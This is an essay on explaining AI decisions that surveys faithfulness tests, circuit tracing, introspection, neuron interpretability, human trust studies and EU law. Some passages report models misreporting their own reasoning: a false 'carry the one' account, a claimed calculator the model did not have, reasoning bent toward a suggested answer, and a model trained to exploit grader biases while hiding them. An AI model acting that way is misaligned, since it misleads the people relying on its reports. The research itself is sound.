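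Some of the switched answers may have nothing to do with the hint. *From Plausible to Actionable* criticises faithfulness tests for treating single runs as definitive, since a model can give different answers to the same question. If 6% of a model's answers change when the question is asked again, and the new answers are spread evenly over the three other options, 2% will match the hint by chance. If 20% of all answers switch to the hinted option, a tenth of those switches are accidental. In those cases, the test will count a faithful chain as unfaithful because it does not mention a hint that had no effect. Young reduced this problem by choosing settings that make a model's output less random, but ran each unhinted question only once, so the number of remaining accidental switches is unknown.

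*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the hint could steer the model towards option D, and the chain could then contain an argument for D that really does produce the answer. The steps would be faithful, but the chain would leave out what prompted them. That may be good enough for someone checking a proof, but not for the loan applicant if her address prompted a search for reasons to refuse her and the letter lists only the reasons found.

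Researchers can test the stated steps by altering them, as they did with the texts of driving models. If an answer stays the same after someone deletes the reasoning, the reasoning did not produce it. Young describes work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut short Claude models' chains of reasoning, paraphrased them or inserted mistakes to see whether the answers changed. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied considerably from task to task.

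The hint test also stops working as models improve, because it needs models that fall for hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, expect that models will stop falling for them. If a model always ignores the professor's hint, there are no switched answers to examine, but its explanations of ordinary decisions could still be wrong.

### Whether the explanation helps anyone predict the next answer

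Mayne and colleagues propose testing, without any trick, whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do with a similar case. Evaluators also test explanations of classifiers this way. Mayne and colleagues took seven datasets, six of them tables about topics such as heart disease, diabetes and staff turnover, and turned each row into a short description with a yes-or-no question. The seventh consisted of moral dilemmas about driverless cars.

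For example, a model reads about a patient, answers that he has heart disease and explains why. Another language model, the predictor, sees that answer and a description of a second patient who differs in at most two respects, such as age. It predicts what the first model will answer, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

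gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%.

The researchers tested 18 models from five families, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Every model's explanations helped, with gains between 11% and 36.5%. The conclusion was the same with chains of thought instead of self-explanations. These results are good evidence that the explanations are informative.

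The fact that self-explanations help predict a model's answers is weaker evidence that models have special knowledge of themselves. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The replacements did slightly worse in all five families. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The researchers conclude that models have privileged access to their own criteria, and the consistency of the difference supports this. But roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from another model that had seen only the case and the answer. Most of the benefit seems to come from general good sense about which facts matter in such a case, which a well-informed doctor could also have supplied.

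Explanations also misled predictors. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five got the answer wrong after reading one. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. The principle rules out swerving in both cases, so something else, presumably the sex of the pedestrians, changed its choice. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

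The moral dilemmas had the lowest average gain, 6%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. In the income dataset, however, explanations misled most often when the two people differed in education or occupation, while differences in sex, race or age did not have this effect. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models mostly described their use of relevant facts poorly, rather than hiding a social bias. Randomness in the models' answers explains part of the shortfall. Mayne and colleagues estimate that even an ideal predictor would have reached a gain of only 77.8% for one Qwen model, whose actual gain was 35.6%.

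These findings are averages, so an applicant who reads one letter can't tell whether it is one of the misleading few per cent. The bank can find out only by testing that letter against similar cases.

### Tracing a computation

All these tests use only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers can also look for the reason inside the model by tracing the steps from prompt to answer and then interfering with them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024.

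The obstacle is that a single neuron, the unit that computes one of the network's weighted sums, often seems to respond to several unrelated things. So the researchers worked with a stand-in, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Circuit Tracing*. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. They train a second network to imitate the neurons' output, using 30 million units of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers call these units features, but they aren't inputs like income, so "concept units" is a clearer name.
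2. They label a unit by reading the passages of text that activate it. If these are all about Texas, they call it a Texas unit.
3. They run a prompt and calculate how strongly each active unit pushed the others, and the final word, up or down. They drop the weak connections and group similar units by hand. The result is a diagram that leads from the prompt to the answer.
4. Because the diagram describes the stand-in, they treat it as a hypothesis about the original. They go back to the original model, suppress or replace one group of units, and see whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

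Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". The diagram showed Dallas units activating Texas units, which combined with units for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas units with that of California units, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore used the state as an intermediate step rather than simply reciting a memorised phrase, although the diagram also contained a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

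A medical example is closer to the decisions people want explained. The prompt described a woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which one other symptom to check for. The model answered "visual disturbances" and explained that her condition strongly suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never used that word, but the model's units for pre-eclampsia were active before it answered. The stated reason was a real one, because when the researchers suppressed these units, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

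In another case, a man had breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model recommended asking him about chest pain, and its stated reason was that the answer would help tell heart conditions apart. The diagram did not show whether the model had compared those conditions.

### Carrying the one

The best-known mismatch between a model's stated and actual reasoning involves simple addition. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. They found that the model used two main paths in parallel. One estimated the size of the result by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

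The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the computation again in this longer conversation and found the same parallel paths, with no carrying.

The reply is a correct proof that 36 + 59 = 95. It justifies the answer without explaining how the model reached it, like the bank's letter about a debt ratio that its model never calculated. The mismatch does not require any intent to deceive, because nothing in ordinary training makes the model's explanation match its method. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but learned to do sums by having its weights adjusted to reduce its errors.

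They also compared three chains of thought. In the first, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. Its chain included the square root of 64, and units for that step were active, so the chain was faithful. In the second, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the diagram showed no sign of a calculation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of answering without caring whether the answer is true.

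For the third chain, the researchers asked the model to multiply the same cosine by 5 and told it that someone had worked out the result by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the diagram, it got this by dividing the suggested answer by 5, then presented it as a step towards 4. When the researchers suggested other answers, the chain ended with those instead. False suggestions about the square root did not change the final answer.

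This is a version of the hint test that also shows the mechanism, and it is stronger evidence than a chain of thought that leaves out the hint. But the researchers chose the example and had a good idea of what they would find. They also could not show why the model relied on the suggestion, because their method doesn't trace how a model decides which earlier words to draw on. And a calculation missing from the diagram may still have taken place, since the stand-in model captures only part of what the original does.

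### Asking a model about its own state

To test whether a language model can report its internal states accurately, researchers create a state whose content they already know. They find the pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, add it while the model is processing an unrelated prompt, and ask whether the model detects an injected thought. In some trials they add nothing, to check for false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) counts a response as correct only if the model reports an injection and names the right concept or a closely related one.

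*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can sometimes detect and identify a concept injected into their internal activations. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and identified it as related to capital letters. The report came before the injection had affected any of the model's text, so the model could not have inferred the concept from its own words.

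*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a Qwen model with 32 billion weights can report a concept that researchers injected into the earlier part of a conversation. When asked, the model by default reported the injection in only 0.3% of cases, although its intermediate layers carried a clear signal that something had been injected, which faded in the last layers. When the researchers first gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose to 39.9%, while false alarms increased by only 0.6%.

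The document also helped the model identify which of nine concepts the researchers had used. The model's reports carried 0.61 bits of information about the concept without the document and 1.05 bits with it. The second figure is about a third of the maximum, since perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would give log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits.

These results show that a model's statements about itself aren't always imitation, but the statements are still too unreliable to use as evidence. Even under the better condition, the model missed about 60% of the injections. Its reports about the same kind of state also varied greatly with the document it had just read. An auditor who asks a bank's model whether the address influenced its decision could therefore get a "no" when a different introduction would have produced a "yes". Detecting an injected pattern is also easier than reporting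 which of many ordinary influences tipped a decision.

Developers may be able to train models to give more faithful explanations. Mayne and colleagues cite half a dozen recent projects that train models to describe internal information more accurately, and suggest that this skill might carry over to explanations, though that is still a conjecture. They also found signs that explanations became more faithful during the later stages of ordinary training, based on successive versions of one openly documented model.

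### Reading single neurons

Circuit tracing relies on a stand-in for the original model because researchers believed that individual neurons could not be interpreted. One neuron in an image-recognition network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks have more concepts than neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons. In 2026, several groups challenged this view. If they are right, researchers could trace computations through the original model and avoid the errors that a stand-in introduces.

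*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a computation involves about as few neurons as learned concept units, and introduced a method for tracing computations directly through neurons. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. It estimated that in the model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. An earlier project, which Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model.

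On this account, much of the apparent mixing arises because neurons that detect one idea come to detect related ones. A neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. If we look only at the final neuron, it seems to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary, and acknowledges that the percentage depends on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what counts as a single thing.

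A month later, Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examines what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Gospels. The topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a fact is usually spread over many neurons, but that these neurons represent related concepts.

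Both findings depend on people or programs describing a neuron correctly, which means translating its internal activity into language. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how good such descriptions are. AI agents experimented on neurons in another Qwen model and wrote a short description of each. A second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time. However, the comparison passages were random text, which made the task easier than telling apart two passages on similar subjects.

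In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its activity with values a model had simulated from the description alone. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could repair, and it worked only where the neuron was strongly active. So the descriptions capture most of what matters about a neuron but leave out a good deal. Tigges and colleagues add that some neurons have unrelated functions.

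They also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activity at each step increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. This would make explanations much shorter. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 openly available models and found that how much can be switched off depends on the model. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay on fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The largest model has so many more neurons, though, that about twenty times as many had to stay on. Explaining a single word would therefore involve more parts in a larger model, even if each part were easier to read.

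### How far internal evidence can go

People who expect these methods to produce trustworthy explanations can point to experimental evidence, which no self-explanation provides. Replacing Texas with California changes the answer, whatever the model writes about its reasons. The approach also works where a model's own account is known to be useless. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known biases in an automatic grader, and had penalised for mentioning them. One bias favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the units for the grader's biases cut the chance of such an ending from about 48% to 12%.

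Agents that label neurons automatically could also remove much of the labour involved. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that people needed a few hours to understand the diagram for a prompt of a few dozen words. Each diagram covers one word of output, so a 500-word chain of thought would take 1,500 hours at three hours per diagram. Cammarata reports similar findings in open models with trillions of weights. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results also hold for those companies' unpublished designs.

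Results so far give reason to expect only partial explanations. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published diagrams of the successes and stressed that even these show a small fraction of the model's mechanism. Readable neurons don't remove this difficulty, because a reader may understand what each neuron represents and still not know which ones determined a decision. Someone also has to condense a diagram of several thousand neurons into a paragraph for, say, a loan applicant, and that paragraph can be as misleading as any other summary.

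The methods may also find meaning where there is none. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found apparent signs of brain activity. They cite similar results in AI, where several popular methods, including feature attribution and some causal analyses, produced plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and stating its uncertainty. Interventions give some protection, but not all of them are informative. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the way they intervened guaranteed that some of the effects they measured inside the model would agree with the diagram, and they put most weight on changes in the final output.

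The sceptics have the stronger case about complete explanations, at least when a decision follows thousands of words of reasoning. The evidence for narrower claims is already good. Researchers can check whether a model used the intermediate step it described, as they did with the square root.

If a bank employee already suspects an influence, such as the address, changing that input and rerunning the model takes less work than examining the model's internals. Each version still needs perhaps twenty runs, because a language model's answers vary. Internal methods may be most useful for suggesting influences nobody had thought to test. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. Purpose-built classifiers usually recognised harmful text better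 than neurons did, but building one requires labelled examples, so somebody must already know what to look for. If an unexpected group of neurons were active whenever the bank's model refused a loan, the employee would know what to change and test next.

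## What people understand and do with explanations

An employee who discovers that an applicant's address was decisive in a refusal still has to explain this to someone, such as the applicant or a manager who can overrule the model. The experts consulted in 2018 wanted lay people to understand AI decisions, though one agreed only because they saw understanding as a good way to generate trust. Many experiments now provide evidence relevant to that hope, but they measure different things.

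Someone who understands the bank's model can predict what it will do with another applicant, but questionnaires often measure only whether people feel they understand it. Trust is an attitude towards the system, whereas reliance, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, is a choice about what to do with its advice. An employee relies on the model appropriately if she follows it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. The refused applicant needs to be able to contest the decision. An explanation can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another.

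### What people expect to hear

The computer scientist Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* draws on philosophy and psychology to examine how people explain things to each other. He found that everyday explanations are contrastive, meaning they address why one thing happened rather than another, and selective, because people pick one or two causes out of many. They are also social, part of a conversation in which the speaker considers what the listener already knows. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) adds, citing other work, that people should be able to ask follow-up questions, and that something obvious to an AI expert may baffle a specialist in another field.

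By Miller's criteria, "You had two defaults last year, and the people we approved had none" is a better answer to the loan applicant than a chart of twenty weights. But the bank may select the causes that suit it, and a false explanation can meet all of the criteria.

People also differ in the style of explanation they want. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), lay people judged contrastive and selective explanations in six written scenarios, and their judgements varied with the setting and the person. In one scenario, a 67-year-old retiree asks her bank's chatbot whether she was refused a loan because of her age or because she is retired.

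### Predicting a model and missing its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence on understanding. It reports four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments, and everyone with a model saw the same predictions. The experiments varied whether the model used two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and whether people could see its weights.

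In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. Those who saw the weights of the two-input model were clearly the best at guessing its output, so a simple, visible model improved understanding. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people given the eight-input model with its workings hidden, even though following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

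Seeing the weights also made people worse at catching a serious error. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an apartment the researchers had made up for the test, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see this weight corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The result was the same with 750 new participants and lower prices.

The researchers suspected that participants were too focused on the formula to notice how unusual the apartment was. In a later experiment, they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference nearly disappeared. People who saw the weights also corrected errors better when they had to estimate every price before they saw the model.

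The finding about errors rests on very few apartments. For a less extreme apartment, with two bathrooms, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far people departed from the model. The finding is still a good reason to doubt that a readable model is enough to make its users vigilant. A warning that few past borrowers resemble an applicant might help a bank employee more than a full list of weights.

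### Trust in explanations with nothing in them

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. The panellist who hoped to generate trust through explanations was therefore broadly right, but an explanation may not need any content to have this effect.

Psychologists had already found that people are more likely to grant a request if it comes with a reason, even one that conveys no information. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and Krémer tested how such empty explanations affect trust in a program that recommends food. An empty explanation from a bank, for example, might be "We refused your application because of the result our system calculated from your data." They divided 30 people into groups that got no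 explanation, a real one or an empty one. People trusted the program about as much with empty explanations as with real ones, but with so few people, the study could easily have missed a difference.

Later results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an experiment in which empty explanations raised trust only if people thought a human had written them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to pick out winning Eurovision songs. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019), Nourani, Kabir and colleagues found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy if its explanations made little sense to them. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations lowered trust in a very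 accurate system and did not change trust in a very inaccurate one.

People therefore notice when an explanation looks silly. A false explanation that looks sensible is more dangerous, and expertise offers limited protection against it. *How do I fool you?* (2019) tested 41 domain experts with a model that they considered untrustworthy when they could see how it worked. Misleading explanations of the same model led experts to trust it. Their trust depended mostly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. They were right to look for these features, but the misleading explanations hid the model's use of them.

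### Following bad advice along with good

Bank employees who check a model's recommendations need to know when to overrule them. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help with this. The researchers asked 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words.

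On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words reached 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on beer reviews, book reviews or logic questions, even when a person had written the explanations. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. But on book reviews, explanations helped people resist wrong advice. Most people found the AI's errors on that task easy to spot, which may have taught them to be careful.

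Bansal and colleagues also noticed a flaw in earlier studies that had reported benefits. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the AI and its explanations, while the AI alone spotted them 87.0% of the time. The explanations might have just persuaded people to follow the AI, which was more accurate alone than people were with its help.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, show the same pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, mostly with traditional AI. Its update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), uses AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and had covered 420 papers by October 2026. The effects in the table are differences in performance divided by the spread of people's scores,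 and researchers usually call 0.5 a medium effect.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Effects measured | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 (171 effects) |
| Role of explanations | No significant difference | Larger gains over people alone |

The new finding about explanations is encouraging, but it concerns gains over people working alone, which can come from following a superior AI more often. It also comes from comparing experiments that differ in many other ways, and the researchers treat it as a source of hypotheses.

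Feedback may help make explanations useful. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When people got explanations without this feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (+0.30), but it was based on 24 effects and its range of uncertainty included zero. No study had deliberately varied feedback.

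Feedback could plausibly help people use explanations, since they can hardly learn which ones to distrust if they never find out which answers were wrong. Bansal's participants got feedback after every answer and outperformed the AI, but they did equally well without explanations. A lender would also find feedback hard to arrange, since it may wait years to learn how a loan turned out.

### Professionals with a discriminatory adviser

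Most of these participants were members of the public doing small tasks for small payments. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany to find out whether human oversight stops a biased system from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025).

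The researchers first had 528 other people play the applicants. They added up numbers against the clock, which stood in for job performance, and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI used neither characteristic.

Each professional then chose between two applicants twelve times, with one of the AIs or with none, and earned money according to how well a chosen applicant had done. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the experiment, shows that the screen displayed a grade next to each characteristic. The grades were derived from LIME, which fits a simple model near one case. A man might get two plus signs for his gender and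 a woman two minus signs. The researchers had also told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. Even when an AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. The advice did influence them, however. They slightly favoured women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. Their own preferences affected their choices whichever AI they used.

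The on-screen explanation in this case displayed the penalty for being a woman, but this did not prevent the discrimination. The experiment can't show whether explanations made things better or worse, because everyone who had an AI also saw the grades. The 13 professionals interviewed afterwards tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for guidance on when to override the AI. A professional who sees that gender counted but doesn't know whether she is supposed to object may well do nothing.

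Other reviewers have followed an AI more closely. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington experiment in which people copied the bias of simulated hiring recommendations. The qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants may have had little besides the recommendations on which to base their choices.

### Explanations in conversation

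People can ask a language model follow-up questions, an ability that Miller's survey found missing from charts of weights. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested an assistant that answers questions about another system's advice. Participants' trust and sense of understanding increased, which partly accounted for an increase in over-reliance. Participants who showed on a test that they understood the role of the features performed better with the AI, but feeling better informed did not have that benefit.

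In the two studies reported by *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations from a language model made people rely more on both its correct and incorrect answers, as Bansal's highlighted words had. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. However, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they barely support the answer. Some people may see that a reference exists and not open it.

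Readers are poor at telling a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one. According to a study described in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only faithful or only unfaithful explanations rated answers with unfaithful ones as no less trustworthy. In another study it describes, several methods reduced over-reliance but did not make people better at relying on the model in the right cases. Deliberate deception makes the problem worse. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) also reports that such systems can strengthen belief in misinformation.

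What people already know also affects how they use explanations. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), which tested answers that a model had based on retrieved documents, some participants ignored the explanations because they felt confident about the topic. A loan applicant, by contrast, knows her own finances but is likely to lack the knowledge of credit scoring she would need to check a fluent explanation of it.

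### What a fair test would measure

Asking people whether they liked an explanation is clearly not enough. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose judging it by how much it improves a specified decision:

value of the explanation = performance with it − performance without it

They compare this value with the most that anyone could gain. The lower limit is the performance of someone who knows only how common each outcome is and treats every case alike. The upper limit is the performance of an ideal reader who draws every correct conclusion from the case file.

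Suppose a bank has 100 applicants. Approving everybody would be right for 70 of them, and an ideal reader of their files would get 85 right. Employees who see the model's recommendation get 78 right, and with an explanation they get 80. The explanation adds 2 correct decisions out of a possible 7. If the employees had already been getting 84 right, even an excellent explanation could have added only one, so a disappointing result would be weak evidence about its quality.

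Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation calculated from the case file and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reader, who already has all the information in it. It helps real people because they overlook information or misjudge its importance. An experiment therefore needs a task on which people have room to improve. When Guo and colleagues re-analysed Bansal's data on reviews, they found that the explanations contained almost no useful information that people hadn't already picked up by reading, so the lack of improvement was predictable.

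Explanations had more room to help with fake hotel reviews, because unaided people were bad at spotting them. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Random highlighting contains no information about the review, so much of the benefit may have come from closer attention or a greater willingness to follow the AI. A fair test therefore needs a group that gets an uninformative explanation as well as one that gets none. Researchers should also report results separately for cases where the AI is wrong, because an average can hide the harm.

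Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets a person verify the AI's recommendation. Explanations can make this checking easier. Solving a maze takes minutes, for example, but if the AI draws its route, anyone can quickly see whether the line crosses a wall. *Explain To Decide* (2023) lists studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues that used mazes with 731 people and varied the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the bonus for a correct answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* summarizes the research as showing that the value of explanations depends on the effort they require.

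Guo and colleagues argue that explanations can help even when they don't let people verify an answer. A notice that a model is often wrong doesn't verify any particular answer, but it can prompt people to use their own knowledge. The note about unusual apartments worked this way, prompting people to look at the apartment again without telling them the price. Still, the most convincing account of why some explanations help and others merely persuade is that the helpful ones make answers easier to check. A highlighted word in a review, for example, shows what a classifier responded to, but the reader still has to judge the whole review.

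### Whether a refused applicant can use one

People affected by a decision can check some parts of an explanation more easily than operators can. If a bank writes to an applicant, "You defaulted in March and in June", the applicant knows at once whether this is true, whereas a bank employee would have to investigate.

People seem to want explanations so that they can challenge decisions. Lay participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) said that explanations would help them detect errors and expose discrimination, and one said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." But these statements are weak evidence that people can use explanations in this way. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), participants imagined that an algorithm had refused them a loan of 1,500 euros and read six facts about themselves, such as that they had been employed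 for five years. They couldn't have noticed an error in their employment record, because the situation was imaginary and they had no other record to compare it with.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* argues that a short reason is enough to start a challenge. If a letter gives low income as the reason for a refusal, the applicant can object that the bank's income figure is out of date. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) replies that this depends on luck. In its example, a bank refuses Aisha's application because its records overstate her ratio of debt to income. A letter saying that she would have been approved with a ratio below a certain limit would expose the mistake, since she can work out that hers is already below it. But the bank might truthfully mention some other change that doesn't reveal the mistake.

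The paper proposes instead that applicants be shown the data on file and asked to confirm it, and that the application be run again if anything was wrong. This is cheaper than most explanation methods and more likely to catch a false entry. The paper goes too far in claiming that this check guarantees any error will be found, because people overlook mistakes in long forms. The check also would not help an applicant whose data are correct but whose address should not have counted in the decision.

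According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), researchers have studied how to contest a decision much less thoroughly than they have studied recourse, which means meeting the model's criteria next time. Advice to pay off a loan is useful to a rejected applicant for recourse, but it gives no grounds for arguing that the rejection was wrong.

Even applicants with good grounds for challenging a refusal can fail to overturn it. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes people who receive an explanation they cannot verify, and others who have evidence but nowhere to submit it. In an experiment, researchers could plant an error in some participants' files, vary the refusal letter, and count how many people find the error, how many appeal and how many win. The number who win would depend on the appeal procedure as much as on the letter.

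## The duty to explain in European law

EU law partly determines what the bank's refusal letter contains and how an appeal works. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people rights over data about them. The AI Act adds duties for certain AI systems, while one directive covers consumer credit and another covers work arranged through apps. An applicant's rights under these laws depend on whether a person took part in the decision, what the decision was about and when the bank made it.

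### A right that only a recital names

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require organisations that obtain someone's data to disclose whether they make automated decisions about people. If so, they must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences. Article 15 lets the person request the same information later. When a customer applies, a bank can only describe its system in general, but by the time she asks under Article 15, the bank may have rejected her application and have that specific decision to explain.

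Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, legislation authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

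Recital 71 of the GDPR lists an explanation among the safeguards that should accompany automated decisions, such as the refusal of an online credit application, but Article 22 does not mention explanations. Recitals give the reasons for a law and help courts interpret it, but they create no duties on their own.

Legal scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR created a "right to explanation". Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that it effectively would. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that it would not, pointing out that the European Parliament had proposed putting a right to an explanation in the binding text but the final articles left it out. They read the GDPR's phrase "the logic involved" as a general account of how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it and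 help them use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision.

On the narrow reading, the bank could send the loan applicant a leaflet explaining that it considers income, debts and credit history. On the broad reading, it would have to tell her how those factors led it to refuse her loan.

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars also doubted that a right to an explanation would be much use even if it existed, because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A bank could try to avoid the article by having an employee approve each refusal. According to the paper, the wording of the modernised Convention 108, an international treaty on data protection, is more generous on explanations.

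### When an agency supplies the score

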